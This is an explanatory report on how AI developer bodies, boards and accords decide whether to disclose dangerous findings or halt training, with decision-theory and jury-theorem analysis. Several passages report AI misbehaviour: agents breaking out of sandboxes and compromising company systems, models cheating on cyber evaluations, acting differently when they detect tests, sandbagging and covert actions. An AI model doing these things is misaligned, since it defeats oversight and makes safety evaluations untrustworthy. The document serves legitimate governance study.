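# How AI developers decide together whether to disclose dangerous findings or halt training

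## The bodies through which AI developers decide together

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face two decisions that also affect their rivals and the public. The first is whether to disclose a dangerous finding, in full or in part, to rivals, a government or the public. The second is whether to halt training, either by stopping a run or by holding off starting one, until stated conditions are met.

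Halting training and disclosing a dangerous finding are both hard decisions for a company to make alone. A company that halts training while its competitors continue may lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer, since a competitor's model can bring the same danger a few months later. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who holds authority over AI development, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe that each company can slow only its own pace. Disclosure poses the opposite problem, because a single company can make a finding public for everybody and nobody can then take it back.

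Developers have responded by founding or proposing bodies to handle such questions jointly. A developer body is any consortium, board or committee in which AI developers, or people acting for them, decide together, including both associations of several firms and the board of a single firm. The two kinds differ sharply in their power to compel action.

### Training runs, tests and thresholds

A model begins as billions of numbers, called weights, which at first produce nonsense. In a training run, engineers use thousands of linked chips to pass text, code or practice tasks through the model, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. Frontier runs last weeks or months, and engineers save copies of the weights at intervals. Halting a run is technically simple, because engineers can end the job, keep the latest copy and resume from it later. But a halt delays the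 developer's work, leaves chips idle and lets rivals gain on it.

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators give a model tasks that an attacker might want done and record how far it gets. In cybersecurity, they use collections of hacking problems and "cyber ranges", mock networks that the model tries to break into. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a US House subcommittee that Anthropic's model Mythos was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used collection of hacking problems, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex range built by the UK AI Security Institute. Success on such a test is firm evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better prompt or more computing time might have drawn the ability out.

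A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will act. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for such cases, sets two. A model at the "High" level, which could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also needs safeguards during development, including training.

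If developers agree beforehand on the level that calls for action, they don't have to argue about it under pressure. People still have to judge from incomplete tests whether a particular model has reached that level. They can err by going ahead when the danger is real (a missed danger) or by stopping when it is not (a needless halt). A body tracks safety when it halts training or withholds findings in cases of real danger and not in others. How well it does this depends partly on its decision rule, meaning how many members, and which ones, must agree before it acts.

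Developers decide whether to release a model separately, after training it. A company can finish a run and keep the model in-house, or open it to a few chosen customers. Most of the powers that developer bodies hold, or hope to hold, apply at release, which leaves a gap before it. Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model that spent an hour finding and exploiting holes in its sandbox, a closed testing environment, to post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount a larger episode, in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, between May and July. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. A check in the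 last weeks before release would probably have come too late in both cases.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit industry association. Amazon and Meta have since joined, bringing the total to six members. Elon Musk's xAI is the only major frontier laboratory that has not joined, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

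The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* sets out three mandates: to identify best practices and help develop standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The work centres on large-scale risks, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber attacks. Chris Meserole, the executive director, leads the Forum. Its member firms fund it through fees and oversee it through an operating board of their representatives, which by this description has no outside directors. The Forum's founding statement, *Our purpose*, had promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, alongside a charter, a working group and an executive board.

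None of the three mandates lets the Forum give its members orders, and a member can ignore its best practices. The Forum's account of its governance does not give a voting rule, so an outsider cannot tell whether the operating board needs all six firms to endorse a standard or only four. On its own, the Forum can spend money and pass information between members. Meserole told Congress that it had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, and that all six members had signed a voluntary agreement on sharing information about threats.

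The Frontier Model Forum influences its members' conduct mainly through its admission criteria. Its *Membership* page asks applicants for evidence that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, along with a proven commitment to safety. A model counts as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months, so a firm somewhat behind the leaders can still join. An automatic summary of the criteria on the reference site Longterm Wiki adds that members must have safety reviews that can delay or suspend deployments, and must commit for at least three years. The summary is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, the Forum requires each firm to be able to halt its own deployments and has no power to halt them itself.

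### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The push for a stronger body followed US government restrictions on two Anthropic models. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, TechCentral reports, but had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It then negotiated for two and a half weeks, with no established procedure, to restore them, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had vetted.

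On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would write tests for dangerous capabilities, run them with federal agencies and national laboratories, and set the benchmark scores above which a model counts as frontier-class. Industry would provide most of the funding. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

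His template was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe it as an industry-funded, self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. FINRA can fine brokerages and label high-risk ones "restricted" to warn investors. These powers rest on law rather than on the brokers' goodwill. Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. A body that copied FINRA's funding and board without that legal backing would be much weaker.

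In his essay, Hassabis said his board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he gave no proportions. In his interview with Axios, he described a board with an independent majority, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. That majority matters for a vote on a halt because it could in principle outvote every company on the board if a simple majority were enough, though Hassabis gave no voting rule.

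Hassabis wrote that, if the situation became serious enough, the approach could extend to coordinating a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories "if deemed necessary". Among the plans for multi-company bodies, this single clause comes closest to giving developers a joint say over training itself. It provides for coordinating a slowdown, not ordering one, and Hassabis did not specify who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or what would happen to a laboratory that refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June for a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would resolve the question of refusal by taking the decision away from developers.

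Satya Nadella of Microsoft quickly endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk were supportive but less committed. According to Kahn's summary, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering such a body under the SEC, with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The government half of the plan then stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account of reporting by the news site The Information, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. It also says the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government went any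 further.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei publicly called for a slower pace on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea for such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

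李 gives the fullest list of the Authority's intended tasks. The Authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety incidents, spell out what the laboratories' earlier voluntary commitments require of them, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members thought that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, lacked the resources to do this. Membership was also undecided. The organisers did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models, though a developer might be included later if one of its models reached the thresholds.

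The names circulating for the top posts included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and former White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan. Beth Barnes of the evaluation group METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, were mentioned as possible scientific advisers. Nobody had yet approached some of these people.

As of 28 September, the Authority was still a plan, and Stan noted that its enforcement powers remained undefined. It had lost the part of the July proposal that could have made its decisions binding. Without a statute, such a body can bind a company only through a contract in which the company gives up in advance its right to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a contract that gives an outsider the power to order a halt as a middle step between publishing one's own rules and passing a law. The September reports on the Authority describe no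 such contract.

### The White House Accord

While the three companies were planning their Authority, President Trump and six executives from a partly different group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" was his administration's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

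The accord runs to a single page plus signatures and contains four commitments, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and the chance that a model breaks into systems unprompted.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
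3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to make sure that repairs happen.

The first commitment covers training, which Hassabis's scheme of review before release would not. But it is a commitment to monitor, with no stated point at which training must stop. Each company also makes all four commitments only about itself, so neither Google's auditor nor Meta's board committee has a role at the other company.

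Under the accord, the only thing the companies promise to do together is meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Neither the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) nor Mondaq's legal commentary, *Trump's AI Accord*, mentions a voting rule for those meetings, and antitrust law may limit what the companies can agree there. The accord creates no legal duty, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it morally binding. The omission most relevant to a halt, which Mondaq's commentary also notes, is that the accord does not specify how the board committee should work or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

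Trump also wanted a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). When the pact was signed, it was unclear who would sit on the board or whether its decisions would have any force. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, but this is a group of federal officials whose leaders include the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its task is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

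The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatory companies, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. According to the White House summary reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. By the same day, each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. This is the weakest commitment, though the committee is the only layer with authority over management.

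The meeting also produced a small joint disclosure. AI companies had recently made discoveries about weaknesses in cryptography, and the companies and officials together publicly repeated the government's assessment that these posed no immediate and widespread threat.

A day later, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, guidelines that grew out of a September meeting with King Charles III and create no new powers. Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, was their best-known industry backer. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles assign developers and deployers a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harms and are not meant to shape a future regulatory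 system.

### Boards and committees inside one company

A halt is easier to carry out within a single company than across several, because the people who decide on it and the people who run the chips answer to the same management. In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its own training runs without needing a rival's consent.

OpenAI has two bodies for such questions. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, reviews test results and safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. Under the framework's 2025 version, it makes recommendations that the company's leadership may accept or reject. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, sits above it. When OpenAI made this committee independent of management in September 2024, it said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Delaware's attorney general accepted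 OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025 on stronger terms, which let the committee require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even where the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee can therefore act on a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds. These stated powers cover only releases, so a board that wanted to stop a training run would presumably rely on its general authority over management.

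Anthropic has an unusual oversight group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, according to CNA. The Trust also advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risk. Its control over a training run is indirect, because the trustees choose directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive can have a run stopped. The trustees therefore have great influence over what sort of people will be in charge when a hard case comes, but rather little over a decision that must be made in a day. The directors have some legal room to halt training at the shareholders' expense because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which may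 weigh society's interests against those of its investors.

The value of such powers is hard to judge from their wording. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They propose a demanding standard that requires a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that has been used or tested under independent observation. They also point to rocket launches, where every station answers in turn before liftoff and one "no-go" keeps the rocket on the ground. Nothing public suggests that any of the bodies described here works by that rule.

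### Who can order a halt

No body made up of several AI companies can today order a member to halt a training run. The Frontier Model Forum's mandates do not include that power. At the last firm report, the Standards Authority was still being planned and had no defined enforcement powers. The accord leaves every decision with the company concerned. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The US government is the exception, but its June order to Anthropic took finished models out of use and did not restrict training.

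In a joint halt, each company would thus have to stop itself because it expected the others to do the same. This is harder to arrange because the bodies have different members. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in the Forum, the planned Authority and the accord. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the accord, Amazon and Microsoft belong only to the Forum, and xAI signed only the accord. No Chinese developer is in any of them.

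| Body | Who sits on it | What it may decide | Decision rule | Can it order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Representatives of six member firms | Best practices, research funding, information sharing | Not stated | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned, as of late September 2026) | Undecided; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are organising it | Standards for testing and incident reports, accreditation of auditors | Undecided | No; enforcement powers undefined |
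| Company meetings under the White House Accord | The six signatory companies | Shared standards and best practices | Not stated | No |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (2025 rules) | OpenAI staff | Recommendations on risks and safeguards | Leadership accepts or rejects | No; it advises |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (2025 terms) | Members of OpenAI's board | Safety measures, including a stop to a release | Not stated | A release, yes; the terms do not name training runs |
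| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, among them Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs | Appointment of a board majority; advice on AI risk | Not stated | Only indirectly, through the directors it appoints |
| Anthropic's board | Directors, a majority of whom the Trust can appoint | Oversight of management | Not stated | Yes, within Anthropic, through its general authority over management |

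## When a group judges danger better than its members

A body with the power to halt training would still have to judge when to do so. It could halt safe training or let dangerous training continue, and because one of these errors is usually far worse than the other, counting its correct decisions is a poor way to assess it.

Two hypothetical bodies each review 1,000 training runs, 20 of them dangerous. The cautious body lets 2 of the dangerous runs go ahead and halts 196 of the 980 harmless ones. The bold body lets 6 dangerous runs go ahead but halts 49 harmless ones. The bold body is right 945 times and the cautious body 802 times. But if a missed danger does 99 times as much damage as a needless halt, the bold body's mistakes do as much damage as 643 needless halts, and the cautious body's as much as 394.

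Describing how well a body tracks safety therefore takes two rates. The missed-danger rate is the share of real dangers in which the body goes ahead, which is 10% for the cautious body and 30% for the bold one. The needless-halt rate is the share of harmless cases in which the body stops, which is 20% for the cautious body and 5% for the bold one. Any body can bring one rate to zero by always halting or never halting, so neither rate means much alone. The same rates apply to disclosure, where the errors are publishing a finding that does real harm and withholding one that would have done none.

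### How likely a danger must be to justify a halt

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that the danger is real. Let C be the cost of a needless halt, such as idle chips and ground lost to rivals, and L the loss from a missed danger, counting only harm that a halt would have prevented. Halting wastes C if there was no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C. Going ahead loses L if the danger was real, so its expected cost is *p* × L. Halting is the better choice when *p* × L is larger than (1 − *p*) × C, which rearranges to:

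$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%, and the body should halt at any probability of danger above that. If L is 9 times C, the threshold is 10%. "More likely than not" is the right standard only when the two errors are equally harmful.

Board members can agree on how likely a model is to be dangerous and still disagree about what to do. Suppose they all put the chance of danger at 5%. A member who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless halt will vote to halt, while one who thinks it is 9 times as bad will vote to go ahead. Further testing will settle their disagreement only if it moves the probability below 1% or above 10%.

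Some of this disagreement arises because a company bears most of the cost of its own halt, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If a company bears all of C but only a tenth of L, and L is 99 times C, its private threshold for halting is about 9% rather than 1%. When the probability of danger is between those two figures, continuing the run is in the company's interest, but the public would want it to stop.

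### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for letting a group decide dates from 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published what is now known as his jury theorem. It concerns a majority vote between two options, and has four premises:

1. One option is correct, whatever the members think or do.
2. Each member is right more often than not, with the same probability *p* above one half.
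3. The members' errors are independent, so that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely.
4. Members vote sincerely, for the option they believe correct (which even people who share a goal do not always have reason to do).

Given these premises, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy climbs towards certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is:

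$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the members are right. If five members are each right with probability 0.7, exactly three are right with probability 0.309, exactly four with probability 0.360 and all five with probability 0.168. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.84. But if each member is right with probability 0.4, the majority of five is right with probability 0.32, and adding more such members lowers that further.

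For a developer body, the first premise depends on how the chair words the question. "Is this model dangerous?" has a correct answer, though perhaps one that nobody will learn in time, while "Should we halt?" has a single correct answer only if the members agree on C and L. A vote on the wrong question can go badly even among competent members. If all five believe there is a 5% chance of danger, each will sincerely answer "no" when asked whether the model is dangerous, and the body will go ahead unanimously, even if its threshold for halting is 1%. The body should fix the threshold first and then vote on whether the probability exceeds it.

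The theorem also treats all errors as equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a more general framework that gives each combination of decision and fact its own value, so that a false conviction can count for more than a false acquittal. A developer body needs a framework like this because its majority decisions can become more accurate overall while missing a larger share of real dangers.

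### When one test misleads every member

Independence is the premise most likely to fail, and it can fail even if the members never speak to each other. Suppose all five rely on the same safety test. With probability 0.2, the test misleads them all and everyone votes the wrong way. Otherwise, each member is right with probability 0.875, independently of the rest. Each member is still right with probability 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, as before, but the majority is now right with probability 0.79 instead of 0.84. Adding members cannot raise this above 0.8, because the test would mislead them too.

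| Members | Each right 70% of the time, independent errors | Each right 70% of the time, one shared test | Each right 40% of the time, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Limit as the group grows | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

The shared test also makes unanimity weaker evidence. A unanimous vote of five is right 98.6% of the time when members' errors are independent, but only 67% of the time when they rely on the shared test. That is slightly worse than asking one member, because a misleading test also produces unanimity. A four-to-one vote is almost certainly right in this example, since a split shows that the test did not mislead everybody. Real tests will often mislead most members but not all. Even so, when five members agree, the chair may have only one piece of evidence rather than five.

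Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give the example of a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The government keeps the economists from communicating, but they all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. If one economist gets it wrong, the others probably will too.

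AI developers also share many public benchmarks, including the CyBench hacking problems, and some outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Their staff have similar training, and some have worked for the same companies. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, for example, came from OpenAI. The developers' errors are therefore probably correlated, but any figure for the strength of the correlation is a guess, and the 0.2 in the example is only an illustration.

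### Tests that models recognise or game

There is now good evidence that many models can detect when they are being tested and that some behave differently as a result, which is one way a test could mislead everyone at once.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Those models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones probably score higher. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can answer correctly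 when asked may still not make the distinction unprompted in the middle of a task.

It is less settled whether awareness of a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, and researchers have found effects in both directions.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, found the pattern that most people fear in three open-weight models (ones whose weights anybody can download), which acted unsafely less often in episodes where their visible reasoning mentioned a possible test. For one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate was 24% when the reasoning mentioned a test and 39% when it didn't. If the suspicion caused the better behaviour, the tests understate the danger and make a body that relies on them more likely to miss it. This is only a correlation, though, and in one episode the model reasoned that refusing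 might be the "correct" response to a test, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

OpenAI found the reverse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' scores on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Performance seems to have depended on how the model interpreted the test's purpose. When a model correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs, where the right response would be to ignore them, it succeeded in only 22.8%.

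A body that relied on this test would lean towards needless halts. It could not correct for the bias by adding a fixed number of points, because the gap varied too much between models. It should still keep the test, because it was useful for ranking the models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, although the test was poor at measuring how often each would misbehave.

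Tests of ability can also give misleading results. AISI reviewed its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, and looked for "cheating", by which it means reaching the goal through a route that the rules forbid or the task does not cover. All five models in the study tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. For example, they searched the internet for solutions or attacked machines that were not the target. Unnoticed cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and could lead to a needless halt.

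AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also shows that keeping such results reliable takes a lot of work. Staff read the transcripts behind every published capability result, and to the best of AISI's knowledge, no model cheated to get any of the scores AISI reports. But cheating significantly affected the evaluation group METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the model is little help, since models in AISI's experiments described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

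The opposite danger is sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, treats sandbagging as a possibility that evaluators must allow for, and adds that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that hid a dangerous ability from every evaluator would produce the same kind of false unanimity as in the worked example.

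The same doubt applies to attempts to fix a model's behaviour. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), training the company's o3 model not to deliberately withhold or distort relevant information cut such covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the result. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes that once developers know a model behaves differently under test, they should narrow any safety claim that rests on the test, whatever the cause of the difference. A body of developers following this rule would treat a good score as evidence only about behaviour in tests until somebody had compared it with behaviour in use.

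### How much a group can recover

A group can still judge better than its members when they share information. In the example with the shared test, the majority of five was right with probability 0.79, compared with 0.70 for each member. The economist Krishna Ladha made the general case in a series of papers between 1992 and 1995. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's summary of his work, shared information typically makes votes correlate even when jurors do not influence one another, but versions of the jury theorem hold under much weaker assumptions than full independence.

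Kaniovski (2008) proved for one class of models that positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy, and that enlarging a jury whose votes correlate positively can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size. For very large groups, Pivato (2017) showed in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that a suitable voting rule will still find the right answer if the average covariance between voters (roughly, how far their votes move together) becomes small as the population grows. That condition may hold for an electorate drawing on thousands of separate sources, but it does not hold for a consortium that adds a seventh company and gives it the same test report as the others.

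Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by classifying problems by difficulty. A problem is "easy" if the influences common to all voters, such as shared evidence and accepted theories, make each voter more likely to be right than wrong, and "difficult" if they make each voter more likely to be wrong. Once these common influences are held fixed, the voters' remaining errors can plausibly be independent. The majority vote in a large group will then be right on almost every easy problem and wrong on almost every difficult one. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% difficult, the majority's accuracy approaches 0.8 as the group grows, the same ceiling as in the example.

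Bigger groups are still better under their assumptions, but one of those assumptions is that voters' accuracy is a given amount above 50% at least as often as it is the same amount below. In their example of what happens when this fails, half of all problems are easy, with each voter right 99% of the time, and half are difficult, with each voter right 49% of the time. An individual is right 74% of the time overall. A very large group is right only 50% of the time, because it turns a slight tendency to err on the difficult problems into near-certain error. A government with such advisers would do better to ask one of them than a very large group.

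The natural remedy is to choose members who will not all make the same mistake. If the five members in the example used separate tests, each with an independent 0.2 probability of misleading its user, the majority's accuracy would return to 0.84. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a step in this direction. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house tests on the other's public models. Anthropic's reason, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, was that one research team cannot explore all the possible test scenarios.

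Separate tests of the same model are still not fully independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on one patient. Something unusual in the patient's physiology could spoil every test. Similarly, a model that recognises simulated settings could spoil both Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's. A group would therefore benefit more from members who rely on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI "auditors" that search for ways to make a model misbehave, and each method misses different problems. A member who has spent a month reading logs of real use probably adds more than another expert on the benchmark that everyone else has read.

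Making a group more diverse can lower its accuracy if the new members are less accurate. If three independent members are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. Adding two independent outsiders who are right 55% of the time lowers that to 75%, while adding two who are right 65% of the time raises it to 81%. The number of outsiders also matters, because two outsiders on a board of five cannot outvote three insiders who relied on the same misleading test. This is a stronger argument for the independent majority that Hassabis proposed than the usual one about conflicts of interest, provided that the independent members do not get all their evidence from the companies.

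### Dangers that nobody has seen before

The remaining premise is that each member is right more often than not. This is reasonable for familiar risks, where it can be checked against past judgements. No such check is possible for a danger without precedent, and there are reasons to expect members to be wrong more often than right in the cases that matter most.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem of "incredible truths", in which people find it hard to recognise a very specific truth because the evidence usually fits many alternatives. In its example, a climate panel asked whether temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees will tend to answer "no", which is nearly always right but is wrong whenever the true figure is 2.3. Similarly, a sensible expert will usually doubt a claim that a particular model will cause a particular kind of disaster, and will usually be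 right.

Majority voting can raise a group's overall accuracy while causing it to miss more real dangers. Suppose each member recognises 90% of harmless cases but only 40% of real dangers, and one case in ten is dangerous. Each member is then right 85% of the time, and a majority of five is right 92% of the time if their errors are independent. But the improvement is all on the harmless cases, where needless halts fall from 10% to 1%. The majority misses 68% of the real dangers, compared with 60% for a single member.

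OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that this worry is realistic. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access. Its engineers also took two months to understand their agents' unauthorised traffic. They were skilled and had direct access to the evidence, and a committee of such people reading the same test results would probably have missed the same things. But OpenAI did notice the failures in internal use and built new tests from them, so a second group facing this kind of danger should judge it better than the first. OpenAI cautions that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

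A group can make its task easier by voting on narrower questions. Evaluators can read the transcript to check whether a model really broke into a test network unaided, and they have done this often enough to learn how reliable they are. A low threshold also helps. If the threshold is a 1% chance of disaster, a member only has to judge that the tests have not ruled one out, rather than predict one. This takes less skill, but it is hard to verify that members do it well, because a run is almost as likely to end without harm if the danger was 5% as if it was 0.1%. Members could therefore misjudge such probabilities for years before anyone could tell from their record.

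## How many members must agree to disclose or to halt

Whether a dangerous finding is disclosed can depend on how many members must agree, even if nobody's judgement changes. Suppose the five members of a developer body have each studied a finding, and one thinks the public should see it while the other four disagree. The finding comes out if any member may publish alone, but stays secret if a majority must agree.

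*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what goes wrong when each member may act alone. In its set-up, several people who care only about the common good can each take a step that affects everyone. Each person takes the step if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. When the step is harmful, most people hold back, but it still happens if one person badly overestimates its value. Harmful steps therefore happen too often, even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

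Bostrom and colleagues give a real example of disclosure. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then pieced it together and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. They are surer that Thomas Austin was wrong to bring a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could also have done. He believed a few rabbits could do little harm.

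### Five members and a harmful disclosure

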